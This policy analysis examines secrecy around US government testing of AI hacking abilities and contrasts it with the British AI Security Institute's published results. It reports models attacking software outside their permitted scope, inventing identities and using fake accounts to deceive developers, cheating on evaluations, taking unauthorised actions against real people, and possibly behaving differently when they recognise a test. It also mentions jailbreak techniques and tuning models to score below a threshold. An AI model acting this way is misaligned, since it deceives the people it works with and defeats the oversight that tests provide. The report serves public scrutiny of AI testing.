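Despite the refusal, the index shows that the framework is only seven pages long. Five weeks before the date on the framework, officials were already telling developers which partners could have early access, so they had begun making these decisions before they finished the rules. The government identified the draft executive order as its record on the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle. The index lists no terms for companies that join Gold Eagle, which could mean that no such document exists or that the agencies' searches missed it.

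### How strong are the grounds for refusal?

The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the names of the trusted partners. It explained in its letter that the messages drew on confidential customer lists, which companies commonly treat as trade secrets. A list of organisations with early access to a model that is good at hacking would also help thieves choose targets. The case for withholding the criteria for choosing partners would be much weaker, because the criteria need not name any customer.

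The case for withholding the entire framework is harder to assess. The government now cites Exemption 1, although an official described the framework as unclassified in August. The official may have been mistaken, or someone may have classified it later. The classification order allows classification even after a request arrives, but only if officials review each document separately and a senior official takes part. As Bot Mutiny quotes it, the letter also warns of "grave damage" to national security, which matches none of the order's three classification levels. A judge could reasonably ask who classified the framework, when and at what level, though loose wording doesn't prove that the classification is improper.

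Developers had seen the framework in draft, but this may not help Protect Democracy. The Reporters Committee notes that, according to the federal appeals court in Washington, disclosure to a few people might not make classification inappropriate. Another exemption relies on the 2015 cybersecurity law, which protects information about threats and defences that companies share with the government. Review procedures that officials wrote do not obviously qualify. Exemption 5 is weaker for a finished framework because deliberation normally ends once officials adopt a policy. However, the government also claimed protection for presidential communications, which can cover final documents.

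The government also claimed that it could not reasonably separate any releasable part of the 60 pages. That seems implausible, because companies must understand the framework in order to volunteer, but it may be true if nearly every sentence refers to the classified test. A judge could settle this by reading seven pages in private. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions when it reported on the case in November, and none appears to have become public by early December.

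### What lawmakers asked, and what they were told

The earliest known question from Congress about CAISI's halted reports came from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina. In his June *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he wrote about reports that officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings, and noted how much authority the executive order gave the NSA director. The Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August, two months after Budd's letter.

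A bipartisan group of lawmakers also demanded to know the legal basis for the June export controls. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the Commerce Department's directive led Anthropic to suspend public access to the two models worldwide within 90 minutes. The department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. If a secret assessment of the models prompted its decision, neither customers nor most lawmakers could check whether the assessment was sound.

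On 3 August, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to senior officials about limits on access to advanced models. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They argued that sudden restrictions under a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models, and that a rigorous and predictable process would need a law.

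As the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, Warner was one of the Gang of Eight. He may have received private briefings about the framework, but he could not have used them to explain the policy to the public. This may be why the senators wanted an unclassified answer.

The deadline passed on 2 September without a published reply. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported a further push for answers on 6 October. The administration may have replied privately. It could also legally ignore the letter, because the five senators belonged to the minority party and had not written on behalf of a committee.

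### Is CAISI still independent?

An overseer who receives a finding also needs to know that nobody changed it on the way. That concern grew on 8 November, when ABC News published the Associated Press story about CAISI's informal reporting to a White House office. The story did not name the office, and its details are uncertain because its sources, two former officials, spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for current staff.

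Some critics fear that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or alter or mute its findings to please AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts would carry out AI policy. Others see an advantage in being closer to President Trump, which could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

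The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it instead cited the Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI's risks that the President had commissioned from his science advisers. It also promised that the US would continue to lead in AI.

Outsiders would struggle to detect a changed finding while the centre publishes no assessments, although the reported arrangement does not show that anyone has changed one. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, analyse the results and share the data with the public. An engineer who distrusts the official conclusion about a car can examine that data. Only someone with access to the original transcripts, such as another testing agency or the Commerce Department's inspector general, could check a CAISI test in the same way.

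Informal reporting could make findings harder to check. A phone call may leave no record of what a White House official asked CAISI to change. If the official wrote an email, the government might withhold it as deliberation or a presidential communication. The Freedom of Information Act covers the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office but not the National Security Council, so access would also depend on where the official worked. A simple precaution would be to preserve the testers' original conclusions alongside every later version and record who requested each change.

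### Bills and the next Congress

Several bills would change what developers have to tell the government. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act, which would set up a framework for testing advanced models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. It also covers the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to be able to shut down the most powerful systems.

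The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, an earlier discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require the largest developers to have outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. Penalties could reach $1 million a day. The draft would also block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, a provision that safety advocates criticized.

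These measures could produce more findings and make it harder for companies to hide them. But a company's duty to report to an agency does not oblige the agency to tell Congress. A bill could require CAISI and the NSA to report their test results to named committees on a fixed schedule, with a classified annex for the methods. The annual reports on secret software flaws are a precedent, though they go only to the intelligence committees and contain little more than totals.

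After the November elections, Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, among many other subjects. Committees controlled by Democrats who could only write letters in 2026 will then be able to subpoena the framework and CAISI's unpublished assessments.

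More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to find out why and advise Congress on a response. The caucus could work faster than a committee, but it has no power to demand records, so it will learn only what those contacts are willing and legally able to share.

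## What is gained and lost by not publishing findings?

Secrecy is easiest to justify for attack prompts and other details that a reader could use to cause harm, and for test questions that publication would spoil. The case for hiding scores and conclusions is weaker. The British government published many of them in 2026, and no resulting harm appears to have come to light. Secrecy also leaves fewer people able to find the mistakes in a test, and even well-known AI tests contain many.

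### Could a finding guide attackers?

An August 2026 opinion column in Semafor criticises the White House for keeping its testing framework secret. The columnist still thinks that knowledge of new hacking attacks and defences is something "you'd want to keep private anyway", and that the tests are mainly useful for giving the US government a head start.

Even a chart of scores can help an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* includes a chart showing that the model got further into a simulated company network as it used more tokens, the small chunks of text that models process and users pay for. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, relays Drew Breunig's lesson that defenders should spend more on finding their flaws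 than attackers will spend on exploiting them. A criminal can conclude from the same chart that spending more will get them further into a network.

Even if agencies withhold their findings, attackers can learn most of the same information elsewhere. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. Keeping a government score for Astra secret would therefore have hidden very little.

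Keeping a model's abilities secret also protects people only briefly, because open models soon catch up. In July 2026 AISI found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Attackers can therefore download a model comparable to a closed one within about half a year of the closed model's release, even if they never hear of its score.

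None of this supports publishing a working prompt or an unpatched flaw, which attackers could not easily get elsewhere.

### Would developers train on the tests?

A model can pass a published test by memorizing the answers. Developers can cause this unintentionally, because they train models on huge amounts of web text that may include the questions. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

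A developer that knew the questions in the classified benchmark could also deliberately tune a model to score just below the threshold and so avoid the 30 days of government access. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI named this as the main limitation of its September results. A full public description of a simulation might help later models recognise it.

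These are good reasons for hiding test questions, but not for keeping a testing programme's rules or scores secret. The Semafor column points out that governments don't approve medicines by secret methods or run secret car-safety tests. The comparison works better for rules than for questions, because a carmaker that prepares for a known crash test still has to build a stronger car, whereas a model that memorises the answers may be no safer.

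### Would companies share less?

Developers cooperate with CAISI voluntarily. A company might stop handing over models if it expected bad results to be published, because they could reduce its sales. Egan and colleagues reported that some companies' lawyers already worry about legal risks, and publication would add to those risks.

British experience does not support this fear so far. After AISI published its April results on Mythos Preview, it received a newer version of the model, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported stronger results in May. AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and published an unflattering account in September. By December it had tested and reported on GPT-6.2 Astra. In Washington, OpenAI argued in June for giving CAISI more resources and responsibilities, Hindustan Times reported, even though CAISI had been publishing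 assessments until shortly before.

Companies may tolerate publication because they negotiated what AISI could reveal. The institute's posts on Mythos Preview do not mention whether Anthropic had a veto. Anthropic's later decision to withhold Claude Mythos 5.1 followed a reported White House request, so it is poor evidence that publication drives companies away.

Secrecy can also discourage companies from taking part. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* argues that developers can't examine what the classified benchmark measures or check that officials apply it equally to their rivals. They may decide that volunteering is not worth their time.

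### Could results expose intelligence work?

Outsiders can't easily test this argument. A hacking benchmark might include flaws that the NSA exploits abroad, and a foreign government could use a published list of the tasks that models solved to learn which flaws to repair.

An agency can reduce the problem by building some tests from material that isn't secret. AISI did this with Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional research company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. AISI published the results on 1 December, even though the NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA. This approach can't work for every test, because a test of whether a model knows classified weapons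 designs has to contain classified answers.

### What defenders and buyers can do with a result

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute publishes because policymakers, industry leaders and the public need to understand how fast AI is developing. The Zero Energy results can help them do so. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

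In a companion post, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to patch flaws within hours rather than days. A hospital's security manager can take those figures to whoever controls the budget, and it would be much harder to delay acting on them than on a general warning that AI is getting better at hacking.

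In AISI's September simulation results, GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's protective filters switched off, completed attacks on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* relayed these findings to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, whom such an agent would try to fool. A company choosing between the models could also use the figures to decide which websites an agent may reach.

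But defenders may not need the evidence to follow the advice. Help Net Security notes that the NCSC's recommendations largely match those of CISA and other agencies, so officials could issue them without revealing any score. Attackers may also react faster than defenders. A criminal can switch models in an afternoon, while a small hospital may be unable to patch within hours, even after a clear warning. Publication then mainly helps organisations with the staff to respond, although withholding the findings would not help the small hospital either.

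### Who finds the mistakes?

OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them, about 82 problems or 16 percent of the full set, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The error rate is probably lower among the remaining problems, because OpenAI looked where models kept failing. Still, human reviewers had already screened the full set, which is why it is called "Verified".

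FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had similar trouble. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, issued a correction, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42 percent of all the problems.

AISI has found faults in its own tests too. A misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, which made the test easier than AISI intended. In July, AISI also reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability, which can inflate scores.

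The classified benchmark probably contains some mistakes of this kind. Suppose it has 100 hacking tasks, the threshold is 75, and 20 tasks have faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A model that can solve 85 percent of the tasks would pass about 68 of the 80 sound ones and none of the faulty ones, for a total of about 68. Officials would not designate it a covered frontier model, even though its real ability was well above the threshold.

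The officials who built the benchmark have the access to notice an error in it, but they may share the assumptions that caused the error. A developer could spot a wrongly rejected solution if it saw the transcripts, but the executive order gives it no right to see them. CAISI's testers may not be involved, and university researchers would have no access. The Federation of American Scientists memo likewise warns that no outside party with technical expertise could correct errors. It adds that errors could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

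Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it properly. SWE-bench Verified had been public for about 18 months when OpenAI released its audit. Epoch keeps most of FrontierMath's problems private but still corrected them, so the owner of a secret test can fix it by continuing to look for errors. Epoch had a strong reason to look for them, because other people relied on its published scores. An agency that publishes neither questions nor scores is under less pressure to do the same.

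Published results also let outsiders check what companies claim. Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's hacking ability, since GPT-5.5 matched it on several benchmarks without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathered the public evidence on the dispute. Willison thought AISI's independent results supported Anthropic. If AISI had kept them secret, readers would have had to rely more on Anthropic, which sells the model.

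### Can officials bury or slant a result?

In October 2024, researchers at a conference in Virginia spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise led by NIST. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, as well as weaknesses in a government standard that companies use to assess AI. NIST finished a report but did not release it after the change of administration. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) reports that officials held back several NIST documents because the documents might conflict with the new administration's policies. MPost is a secondary source, so its account of the motive may be unreliable. If it is right, companies missed a warning about the standard for reasons unrelated to keeping the findings from attackers.

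Selective publication is harder to detect than a complete halt. In July 2026, weeks after officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing assessments, AISI released a joint evaluation with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The evaluation found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. The result may be sound, and one case doesn't establish a pattern. But if officials approved only comparisons that favored American models, readers would get a misleading picture from accurate reports. Agencies could guard against this by committing, before they know an evaluation's results, to publish them.

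Officials can slant a public report too, by softening the summary or leaving out the worst result. Publication may even increase the temptation, because a bad score can lower a company's share price. Testers might write more bluntly for a few colleagues with security clearance, but that candour has little value if the official who receives the report can ignore it without anyone knowing.

### What the British institute disclosed

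AISI's publications are useful evidence because the institute tests many of the models that interest US agencies.

| Publication in 2026 | Main results disclosed | Limits that AISI acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| April: Claude Mythos Preview | 73 percent success on expert-level hacking exercises; takeover of a 32-step simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts | No active defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms |
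| May: a newer version of Mythos Preview | Takeover of the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, and of a second network in 3 of 10 | Small, undefended networks; few long tasks for measuring trends |
| September: GPT-6 Astra | Attacks outside the permitted scope in 29.2 percent of runs | The model may have noticed that it was in a simulation |
| December: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Takeover of Zero Energy in every completed run | No human defenders, and the router mistake |

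The April and May posts give scores, budgets and general descriptions of the tests. They contain no transcripts, attack code or individual test questions, and AISI does not explain in them what it withheld or why. AISI also initially kept at least one figure internal. In February it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, but it did not publish this estimate until May, when two newer models had already exceeded the trend.

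The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as believing that the Astra models' abilities "likely exceed what we have shared". AISI meant that its measurements were a conservative estimate, because the models had behaved in ways it had not seen before. Out of context, the quote sounds like an admission that AISI was hiding results.

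AISI sometimes also publishes methods. In February it described an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Describing such a technique reveals much more of what makes a finding dangerous than publishing a score does.

AISI has also disclosed its own failures. Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents in its tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to the technical paper that Willison quotes. Any danger came from running the tests rather than from publishing the results.

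No attack appears to have been publicly linked to these publications. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British department, but does not connect them to anything AISI published. The absence of a known link is only weak evidence that publication is safe, since attackers rarely say what they have read. It is better evidence about publishing scores than about publishing methods, because AISI mostly disclosed scores in these evaluations.

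### Between full release and silence

Delaying publication works well for flaws that someone can fix. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), for example, described flaws in ChatGPT Agent only after the company had repaired them. But waiting for a fix could delay publication indefinitely if none is foreseeable, as when a model gives expert help with viruses. If the publication date were set in advance, officials would have to justify each extension.

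A summary can come out sooner than the full findings. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, has them attack current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws, so a successful attack may reveal a weakness in products that customers use. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how the model did at each level of difficulty but omits the technical details of flaws that may still be unpatched. Customers learn that the danger is growing, but without those details they can't check Irregular's work.

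AI may also make it less safe to publish only a summary. In October AISI published research on whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. If agents become good at this, a reader could use one to reconstruct a dangerous method from a general description.

Publishing the method while keeping the questions secret protects a test from memorisation and still lets outsiders criticise its design. In its May post, AISI says that it timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest, and that only six tasks would take a human eight hours or more. Readers can use these details to judge how far to trust the trend. But they couldn't find faulty tests like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, because that requires seeing the questions. An agency could release the questions once they become too easy for models, provided the answers aren't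 dangerous in themselves.

Officials could also publish the rules around a secret test. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. An attacker would learn almost nothing from these criteria. The memo cites CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry that never published clear membership criteria. Large cloud and security companies dominated its initial membership, and CISA's own advisers later asked for more transparency.

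To review the questions themselves, the memo proposes using people from outside the agencies who already do classified work at federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. A centre would run each model against the benchmark on secure computers and keep full logs. It would then report whether the model exceeded the threshold, fell short of it, or could not be classified, and the NSA director would make the final decision. The memo roughly estimates that the first year would cost $30 million to $75 million, at least three times CAISI's annual budget.

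Developers could not fund these centres, which would protect the reviewers from commercial pressure. But the Defense Department pays for them, and the NSA is part of that department, so a centre might hesitate to embarrass its sponsor. The proposal also asks the centres to test models rather than audit the benchmark, although staff reading the logs would probably notice correct solutions that it rejected. The Defense Department could explicitly assign them that audit and let them publish how many tasks they examined and how many were faulty. OpenAI published both numbers for SWE-bench Verified, and the centres could do the same for a secret benchmark without revealing any questions.
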